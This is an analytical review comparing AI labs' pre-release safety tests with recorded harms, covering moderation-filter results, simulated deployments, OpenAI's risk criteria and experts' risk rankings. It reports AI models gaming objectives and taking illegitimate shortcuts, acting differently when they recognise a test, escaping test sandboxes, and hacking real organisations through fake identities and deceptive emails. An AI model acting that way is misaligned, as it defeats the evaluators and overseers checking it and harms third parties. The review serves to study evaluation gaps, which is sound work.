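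The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those about making models more capable. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of its own study, wrongly treats it as a share of safety work when it claims that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. The companies had about 255 safety papers after the same adjustment for authorship. If their papers on the high-risk subjects were as likely to concern safety as those in the whole collection, about 32 of the 255 would be on those subjects. That is about one in eight, which is still low.

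The keyword search is imprecise. A laboratory test of medical exam questions could match because its abstract mentions clinicians, even though no hospital was using the model. The terms for misinformation include spam and phishing, but the lists contain nothing specific to voice cloning, suicide or self-harm. The study also leaves out system cards, where labs report many of their tests. It ends about 18 months before the cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both include mental-health tests.

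A company can publish research on a harm without testing its products for it. In spring 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT too flattering. In an account quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific deployment test for this behaviour. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its deployment process.

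Strauss and colleagues suggest that researchers use lawsuits as a guide to neglected harms. They point to the families suing Character.AI, nearly 30 copyright cases and the trouble caused by invented legal citations. This is a sensible approach, and the handful of papers on copyright does look small compared with the amount of litigation. But lawsuits are also a biased guide, since authors can sue much more easily than scam victims can.

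### Comparisons closer to system cards

No published study seems to compare frontier system cards directly with incident records. Allmendinger and colleagues used a similar method, but they examined SEC filings, and their sample excludes private companies. That is a large omission, because OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) maps what companies and outsiders test for but does not compare this with incidents.

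The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) discusses test results and incidents side by side but doesn't measure how well they match. It concludes that misuse and crime are among the most pressing risks. The tests it cites show that models are increasingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, while deepfake fraud is prominent in the incident records it describes. The two kinds of evidence seem to agree partly because the report puts fraud, cyberattacks and dangerous knowledge in one category, even though a lab could greatly reduce the risk of cyberattacks without preventing frauds such as fake kidnappings.

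Some newer work is narrower but compares tests and failures more directly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares 336 public records involving AI agents with InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection tests. These tests simulate attacks on the agent, so they miss failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

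*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares pre-release forecasts with how models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series behaved after release. The researchers simulated each new model's deployment by running it on real prompts. The simulations predicted the rates of misbehaviour, and how they would change, considerably better than existing tests. They would also have revealed "calculator hacking", a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its objectives, before the model was released. Unlike incident databases, the study gives a rate of misbehaviour in actual use, but it doesn't record whether anyone was harmed.

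## Would the existing tests catch the harms that get reported?

OpenAI's test of "unauthorized voice generation" covered only a safeguard on OpenAI's own model, although its name also fits the fake kidnapping in Colorado. A test's name indicates which harm its designers had in mind, but whether the test would detect that harm depends on the inputs testers use, how much of the finished product they run, and what they count as a failure.

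In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a score. They found that 81% test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less serious harms. Many measure stand-ins for harm, such as a toxicity score or how often a model refuses a bad request, but halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the damage from toxic text.

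### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* starts from reported incidents and examines what failed in each. The researchers collected 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. In each one, AI had plausibly harmed someone under 18 or created a credible risk of doing so. The systems include social media feeds, robotaxis, toys and school cameras as well as chatbots.

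Two researchers independently coded each incident and then settled their disagreements. They recorded one harm to the child, one harm to society, and one "failure mode", meaning the most immediate thing that went wrong. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, about a third, and psychological harm for 409.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
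| Deployment and organization | 779 | 59% | The system's use violated the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

The coders' agreement before discussion, on a sample of 150 incidents, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, where 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so the study treats its findings on failure modes as provisional. The coders had most trouble telling a violation of norms from a breach of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Both types in each pair belong to the same row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the counts for individual types.

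The study concludes that tests of the model cannot by themselves anticipate the harms that children most often suffer. That is plausible, but the researchers ran no tests and did not check whether the systems involved had passed any. Testers can also find some deployment failures. In 2023 Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and it discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study classes this as a violation of norms, but the Washington Post report it cites was based on tests, and Snap's staff could have opened the same kind of account. The 15% in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how many incidents testing could have prevented.

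### An image app, a companion chatbot and a weapons detector

Three cases that the study describes in detail give a better idea of what a test could have found.

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make nude images from ordinary photos of female classmates, and the images spread through messaging groups. Testing the app's model could have confirmed only that it would undress a real person in a photo, which is what the company sold it to do. Testing a general-purpose image generator would be more informative, because it could show whether the generator refuses such edits and how easily people get around the refusal. Neither test could show whether the girl in the photo had agreed or how many classmates would see the result. A working age check might have kept out the students who made the images, so the study seems to go too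 far when it argues that controls aimed at the user cannot help here because the girls never used the app.

In the companion chatbot case, a 14-year-old boy talked for months to a persona on Character.AI, formed a sustained relationship with it, and died by suicide in 2024. A short test could have shown how the chatbot answered an explicit mention of suicide and whether the app then directed the user to a crisis service. The study lists the lack of a crisis referral as a contributing failure, so even this simple test might have found something important. But the study's main point is that the relationship as a whole can do harm even if no single reply breaks a rule, so a test that scores replies one at a time could pass every one of them. Signs of dependence, such as hours of daily use or withdrawal from friends, would show up in usage records or in the boy's life.

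In the third case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed him. A test of the model could have measured how often it raises false alarms, but even a low rate can matter in a school. If cameras captured 1,500 students ten times a day each, and the detector was wrong once in 100,000 sightings, the school would get a false alarm about every seven school days. What happens after an alarm depends on the school and the police, and the study attributes the severity of this incident to the lack of a human check before the armed response. It still counts the case among the 196 model failures because the coders judged the detector's unreliability to be the failure most directly involved in the harm.

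### Real conversations that moderation systems missed

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards on real conversations that had gone wrong. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept the 68 for which they could obtain all or much of the conversation. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, in which the chatbot behaved properly. They ran both sets through ten moderation systems, which are filters that companies place around a chatbot to flag unsafe content. For comparison, they asked three general-purpose models to do the same job.

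| System | Problem conversations flagged | Corrected versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| LangChain evaluator | 69% | 12% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
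| *Gemini 1.5 Pro* | 75% | 3% |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 88% | 4% |
| *GPT-4o* | 90% | 7% |

LLM Guard found the most problems of the ten filters, but it also flagged half of the harmless conversations. Some of the detection rates are generous because, when a filter could not handle a whole conversation, Le Jeune and colleagues counted a problem as detected if the filter flagged any message in the conversation, including the user's.

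Most of the filters were designed to detect other kinds of harm. More than a third of the incidents the team reviewed involved false or invented information, and a filter cannot recognise a false statement without a source to check it against. Others involved a company's own rules, as when a customer service chatbot made a promise it had no authority to make. A hate speech filter isn't broken if it lets such a promise through, but a company that relies on it for "safety" may expect it to catch one.

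The general-purpose models had some advantages. The researchers gave them a list of ten hazards drawn from these same incidents and let them read each conversation as a whole. The models may also have seen some of the more famous cases in training. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating 68 examples as a quantitative benchmark, and they chose incidents that hurt the company running the chatbot, mostly by damaging its reputation. All three models are now old. The results still suggest that instructions and context strongly affect what a safeguard can detect.

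*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for images. Three moderation systems did no better than guessing at recognising stereotypes, but when OpenAI's system flagged an image as sexual, it was right 98% of the time. A low count of flagged images could therefore be good evidence about one harm and almost none about another.

### Long conversations, third parties and finished products

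Harm that builds up is hard to detect even when the system has all the evidence. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real social media videos whose harm lies in the combination of their parts. No model detected more than 40% of these videos. GPT-5.4 detected 19% at best, though it correctly identified almost every harmless video as harmless. This kind of harm is even harder to detect with a companion chatbot, because the parts may be spread over hundreds of sessions.

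Tests of chatbots also concentrate on the user, usually checking whether the model gives that person something harmful or refuses. This works for a user who asks how to hurt themselves, but in Almendralejo the people using the app got what they wanted and the victims were other people. The mother in the Colorado scam wasn't the user either. A lab can include such people in a test by asking what an output would do to the person it depicts or deceives, but a refusal rate alone doesn't measure that.

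Harms can also come from the product built around a model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes how a business might turn a well-tested language model into a companion app. The app store gives it an age rating, the provider asks users their age, and the content policy bans sexual material involving minors. But nobody verifies users' ages, the rating doesn't limit what happens inside the app, and the safety checks assess only one reply at a time. A teenager can therefore still become dependent on the app. Labs know that the product matters. Anthropic, for example, got better results on suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt on its website.

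### Test prompts and ordinary use

Labs often choose test prompts for their difficulty, which is a sensible way to look for rare failures but may reveal little about what most users will experience. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the simulated deployments mentioned earlier, which draw on ordinary use instead. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Software then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools.

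*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared this method with the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts were right in 7, about as often as a coin toss. A reader who saw a Challenging Prompts score improve from one system card to the next would have learned little about whether users were seeing less of the problem.

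For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall at forecasting the rates of all 20 behaviours than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It also underestimated the rate of one behaviour, "calculator hacking", by a factor of 21.

Tests can exaggerate problems as well as miss them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved as agents in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use when they ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models whose output most often misidentified the test's purpose.

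### When a model recognises a test

Current models often identify tests as likely tests, apparently because of the tests' content. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it labelled traditional tests as tests almost every time, but applied that label to only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic.

A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites older results from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A lab that searches a model's written reasoning for words like "test" could therefore greatly underestimate how often the model recognizes one. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties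 that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

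A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap.

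Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling agents about an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose shifted their success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may fit peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Outsiders are starting to check whether such tests measure what their names suggest. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) among the behaviours it will examine. Most of the evidence on whether models recognise tests also concerns alignment. That evidence has little bearing on a weapons detector, and it isn't needed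 to explain why a test of Claude would miss a nudification app.

### What developers can leave to deployers

A developer can reasonably reply that it cannot test every use of its model. Anthropic cannot know how a particular school will respond to an alarm, or whether a business will check its customers' ages. The deployer, here the school or the business, does know and can change the procedure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* largely accepts this. It would make developers of general-purpose models responsible for red-teaming, disclosure and systemic risks, and deployers responsible for age checks, product design and emergency procedures. But the researchers did not record who developed or deployed the systems in their incidents, so this division comes from other literature on governance. Their counts also cannot show how many failures each party was responsible for.

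The reply is weaker when the developer is also the deployer. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, which appeared in most of the AI Incident Database's summer entries on self-harm, delusion and violence. OpenAI controls the interface, the age checks and the response to a crisis, and it can study how people use the product over time. Developers can also test typical uses by other businesses without testing every one. For example, a lab could give its model the instructions of an ordinary companion app, leave out the safety wording from the lab's own website, and see what changes.

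### Tests built from incidents and real conversations

*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) turned incident reports into test questions. Kong drew six risk categories from expert guidelines and two incident databases, then focused on education, which earlier tests had covered less. Using the titles and descriptions of 13 incidents, Kong had a language model write five harmful requests for each, such as asking for answers before an exam. Kong then tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, on these 65 requests and 65 harmless ones. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests.

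This method can produce a new test soon after an incident, but the results depend on what counts as harmful. Of the 65 requests, 37 concern cheating, and many people would not expect a safety filter to block those. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content is still vague and says that educators should help write it. A model also generated the requests to approximate what students might have typed, so the test may contain nothing a real student said, even though it starts from real incidents. RealHarm avoids this problem by using the original conversations, but it can include only the few that became public.

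OpenAI's simulation uses far more real conversations, about 1.3 million across four models, and some of them contain many turns. But the new model writes only the next reply. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for the 20 behaviours it was tracking, each of which a grader can spot in a single reply, but it doesn't show whether simulating several turns would help detect emotional dependence.

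Rare harms are also hard to catch. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and says that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users had one conversation a week, such a failure would happen about 85 times a week. Labs need targeted tests for these cases, and incident reports can help them decide what to target.

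Outside researchers can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 of these conversations, its estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Neither source is much use for studying other companies' products. OpenAI's ChatGPT data excludes traffic from businesses that build on its models, so a companion app running on GPT-5.4 would not have appeared in the simulation.

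## Which gaps can be defended as prioritization?

As far as the public record shows, nobody has caused mass deaths with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to make. Frontier labs still test for this danger much more thoroughly than for fraud, which is common in the incident databases. A lab can have good reasons for this choice, but to judge them, outsiders need to know what rule the lab followed and whether that rule also explains why the lab left out other harms.

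### Why test for harms that nobody has reported?

Learning from failures only works if society can bear the first few. Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes, and a company can study early cases of fraud or bad medical advice to protect later users. But an engineered epidemic could kill a great many people the first time it happened, and nobody could recall the pathogen the way a company withdraws a faulty update.

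OpenAI writes in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new severe risks may require safeguards against harms that "have never been realized".

Incident records also lag behind the models. A harm typically takes about four months to reach the record, and labs sometimes release models only weeks apart, so a lab that waited for incident reports could be several models behind. If a new model can do something no earlier model could, past incidents are little help in predicting how people will use it.

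A harm's priority should depend on how much danger the new model adds. Con artists could write convincing letters long before chatbots existed. But few people have the expertise to develop a new biological weapon, and a model that could replace those experts would remove one of the main obstacles.

Familiar harms also have institutions to deal with them, such as banks and the police for fraud, whereas only a lab, or someone it gives access, can test an unreleased model. This argument has limits, because the police could not trace the callers in the Colorado kidnapping scam, and a lab's control over access is as much a reason to test for self-harm as for weapons.

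### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its written rule, OpenAI "tracks" a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of the rule's criteria. Tracking means testing each major release for the capability and preparing safeguards.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Effect on reported harms |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from frontier AI to a severe harm | Excludes few, since they have already happened |
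| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Makes slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, hard to include |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Excludes nearly every individual incident |
| Net new | Nobody could have achieved the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost | Excludes familiar crimes unless AI makes them much cheaper or more common |
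| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Excludes harms that build up slowly and that society can still correct |

The criteria date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still rating models in the same three categories in November.

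When OpenAI adopted the criteria, it removed persuasion from the framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not track as closely. The harm from a nuclear weapon is obviously severe enough, but OpenAI reasoned that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

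### Two objections to the criteria

One objection is that deaths by suicide are also severe and irreversible. Roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. If ChatGPT's replies led to one extra death or grave injury for every 500 of them, the total would be about 2,600, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe. There is no evidence that the rate is near that high, and chatbots may prevent some deaths. But the definition doesn't require the deaths to happen in a single event, so OpenAI can't rule out this harm just because each case involves one person.

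OpenAI could reply that it can correct failures involving suicide and self-harm, and its published results in that area improved a great deal during 2025. It would have no comparable chance to improve after someone released a dangerous pathogen. That is a good reason to be stricter about weapons, but it doesn't justify a shallow test for self-harm, because the early cases are deaths that a better test might have prevented. Correction also depends on OpenAI finding out about the harm, and most conversations about self-harm stay private.

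The other objection is that prioritizing measurable harms favours the ones labs already measure. Labs have spent years and a lot of money on biology tests, so biological risk now looks measurable. Emotional dependence might look measurable too if labs had spent as much on studying it.

OpenAI's wording partly answers this, since a harm can qualify if the company can build a test for it. Its research categories are also meant to turn poorly understood risks into measurable ones. But apart from nuclear and radiological weapons, those categories all concern models that act autonomously, evade safeguards or underperform on tests, and none covers a slow social harm. The biology tests also require a lot of judgment, as Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 showed. A lab that accepts that much uncertainty about weapons can't consistently reject a test of dependence for being imprecise.

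### When a rare disaster outweighs recorded deaths

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, gives a common scale for comparing harms. Suppose a new kind of model creates a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If the incident databases record 200 deaths a year from some familiar harm, the disaster takes priority, even though it has never happened. If the yearly chance of the disaster is below 0.02%, its expected loss is under 200 deaths and the familiar harm takes priority.

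Experience can't easily show which probability is right, because both make a long run without the disaster very likely. The chance of getting through 30 years without it is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and about 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.01%. Frontier models haven't existed for nearly that long.

The count of 200 recorded deaths is also uncertain. If the databases include only one death in five, the true number is 1,000, and the disaster's expected deaths match it only at the higher probability.

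A lab deciding where to spend its next month of testing also needs to know how much the tests would help. If better biology tests cut the 0.1% chance by a tenth, they would save an expected 100 lives a year. A self-harm test that prevented half of the 200 recorded deaths would save as many, and it might be cheaper.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these numbers for real models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is still working towards structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

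OpenAI's five criteria avoid the problem because "plausible" requires only a possible causal path, not a minimum probability. OpenAI can therefore act before it has good estimates, but it can't use the criteria to show that biological weapons pose a greater expected loss than fraud.

### What 272 experts expect

Surveys of experts are one substitute for a track record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a study under the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gathered the judgments of 272 people on 24 risks. Labs test heavily for some of the largest risks in the study and hardly at all for others. According to MIT Sloan, the participants took part anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. They assessed the period from 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments continue as they are and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce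 the risks.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of the 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, even with the cost-effective efforts, the chance is above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

These probabilities are much higher than those in the invented example, since 5% over five years is about 1% a year. They are also hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 71%. Some of the experts may believe that, but the categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under several, and people are generally bad at estimating small probabilities. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages.

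The ranking supports the labs' attention to weapons and cyberattacks, but not their neglect of the environment and unemployment, which have no section in either of the September system cards. The survey ranks dangers, not tests, so a lab could reasonably answer that testing a model before release is a poor way to prevent job losses. But Noetel also reports that the experts held general-purpose AI developers and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for addressing the risks, so they evidently didn't think developers could leave these harms to others.

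The mix of experts may have affected the ranking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk specialists from large companies, staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, and academics. Many of them work on AI risk for a living, and people harmed by fraud or a chatbot's advice might have ranked the harms differently.

### Did the intrusions of 2026 prove the labs right?

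Labs were testing for dangerous hacking abilities years before an AI model broke into a company on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's framework to December 2023. The framework has covered cyberattacks from the start, when reports of AI-assisted attacks were still rare.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test.

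Other labs then reported their own intrusions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a later search found a fourth case, from January. Meta disclosed a case in August, and Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed three more from a test in May.

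Government testers had similar trouble. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. Their methods included creating fake online identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 attempts to a few connected behaviours.

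These events support the decision to test for hacking before many people had reported it. The tests also seem to have been informative. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

OpenAI predicted the danger but was not ready for it. In its 2025 framework, the company warned that a model able to get around "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's control of every other risk. (A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted software.) In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, paused some training for two weeks and began requiring stronger isolation.

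The tests also made many of the intrusions possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests and that a misconfigured environment gave the models internet access. The UK institute gave its models internet access on purpose. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error as well, but reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability.

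One testing company, Irregular, was involved in cases at all four labs. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), published before Google's cases came out, argues that the story was therefore about a single weak point in how labs test, not about the models. This weak point explains the configuration errors better than it explains the attack on Hugging Face. A badly configured test can give a model access to the internet, but breaking into a real company also requires a model that can do it and will try.

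Testing early is still defensible, provided that the labs contain their tests properly. These intrusions would not have happened without the tests, but models with the same abilities were going to reach customers eventually, and it was probably better to discover the problem in a test than after a criminal attack.

Incident records now also include events from tests like these. The OECD's monitor classifies one such event, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), as harm to property and a disruption of operations. Such entries make the tests and the incident records look more alike, partly because labs are reporting what went wrong in their own tests.

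The scale of the problem is harder to judge. In late September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources. It covers both tests and real use and includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

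A large incident count partly reflects a large number of tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, many times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database. That wouldn't mean misbehaving agents cause more harm than everything in the database, because most of the labs' incidents hurt nobody.

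The 2026 intrusions also did far less harm than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI defines as severe. They are good evidence that labs were right to take hacking and disobedient agents seriously, but almost no evidence about biological weapons.

### Four signs of a principled gap

A company can describe almost any omission as prioritization after the fact. The claim is more believable if the company published its reason before anyone complained about the gap, applies the same rule to similar harms, and changes course when the evidence changes. It is also more believable if someone else covers the omitted harm and has the access needed to do so.

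The table applies these signs to four harms, mostly using OpenAI's framework because its criteria are explicit.

| Harm | Reason published beforehand | Same rule for similar harms | Revision with evidence | Someone else covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes, towards more caution | Not needed, since labs test for it |
| Self-harm | Partly | Doubtful | Yes, in the product | Only partly |
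| Fraud | Only by implication | Doubtful | Little sign of it | Partly, with weak results |
| Environmental cost | No | The rule doesn't apply | No sign of it | Partly |

**Biological weapons** are the easiest priority to defend. OpenAI was already tracking them before it published the five criteria, so it may have written the criteria partly to fit choices it had already made. But it also used them to downgrade nuclear weapons, which suggests that the criteria did influence its decisions. The labs have tightened safeguards as their models improved. Nobody yet knows whether they would cut back their biology tests if several generations of models gave attackers little help.

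The gap on **self-harm** can be partly defended as prioritization. OpenAI says openly that it sets a high bar for severity and covers lesser harms in its wider safety work. Both labs test how their models respond to suicidal users, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor in high-severity situations where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Crisis services and doctors can help the people affected, but they can't test the model before release.

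Limited testing time can explain why the self-harm tests are shorter than the biology tests, but not why a poor result has no stated consequence. Anthropic had already run the tests when it released Mythos 5 with weaker results on suicide and self-harm, and setting a minimum score in advance would have taken little extra work.

OpenAI's framework explains why it excludes persuasion but not why it excludes **fraud**, which presumably fails the severity criterion. But OpenAI's High level for cyberattack covers models that would greatly increase the number of existing kinds of attack, and cheap voice cloning does much the same for scams. OpenAI could answer that a cyberattack can shut down a hospital, while a scam mostly costs money. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI would have to argue for it and estimate the total losses from AI-assisted scams.

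Labs have a better excuse for not evaluating voice fraud, since Claude outputs only text and many scammers use other companies' software. But a text model can still write the messages for a romance scam. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so it is hard to tell whether a lab considered fraud and chose not to prioritize it or never considered it.

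**Environmental harm** falls outside OpenAI's criteria, which concern what a model can do, not what it takes to build and run one. Energy regulators and grid operators can measure a data centre's total demand, but usually only the developer knows how much electricity a particular model used. That is far easier to measure than how much a model would help someone make a weapon. A lab can fairly say that a safety test is the wrong tool for this harm, but that doesn't explain why it leaves the electricity figure out of the system card. It may have commercial reasons to keep the figure private.

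## Which gaps reflect who does the evaluating?

Developers used to publish more about the environmental impact of their models than they do now. They can hardly say that the figures are impossible to produce, and the labs' published priorities don't explain the change. Gaps like this one suggest that the choice of tests depends partly on who chooses them. The reason could be the testers' training, their employers' commercial interests, or their lack of contact with the people a model hurts, and each would lead to different gaps.

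### Seven social impacts, scored

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models from 2018 onward and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Sixteen volunteers scored the reports on seven subjects. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for readers to interpret the result. When two volunteers independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85%.

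Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Each developer's report received a 0 for every subject it left out, while an outside study received scores only for the subjects it examined. Of the 1,302 possible scores for the 186 release reports, 873 were zeros, and without them the average would be about 1.7. So developers give less detail than outsiders, but roughly half of the gap comes from subjects they left out.

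The company columns in the table show average scores. The last column counts an outside study once for each model it tested.

| Subject | Release reports that cover it | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 386 |
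| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

"Data and moderation labour" covers the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and screen harmful material.

These scores don't cover catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that developers had carried out with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, since those dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A company with excellent weapons tests and nothing on bias would therefore score badly. The scores also measure how fully a company reports a test, not how good the test was. The choice of subjects reflects the researchers' own standpoint, since they took all seven from a scheme that members of their team had helped write.

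### Too hard to measure, or no longer reported?

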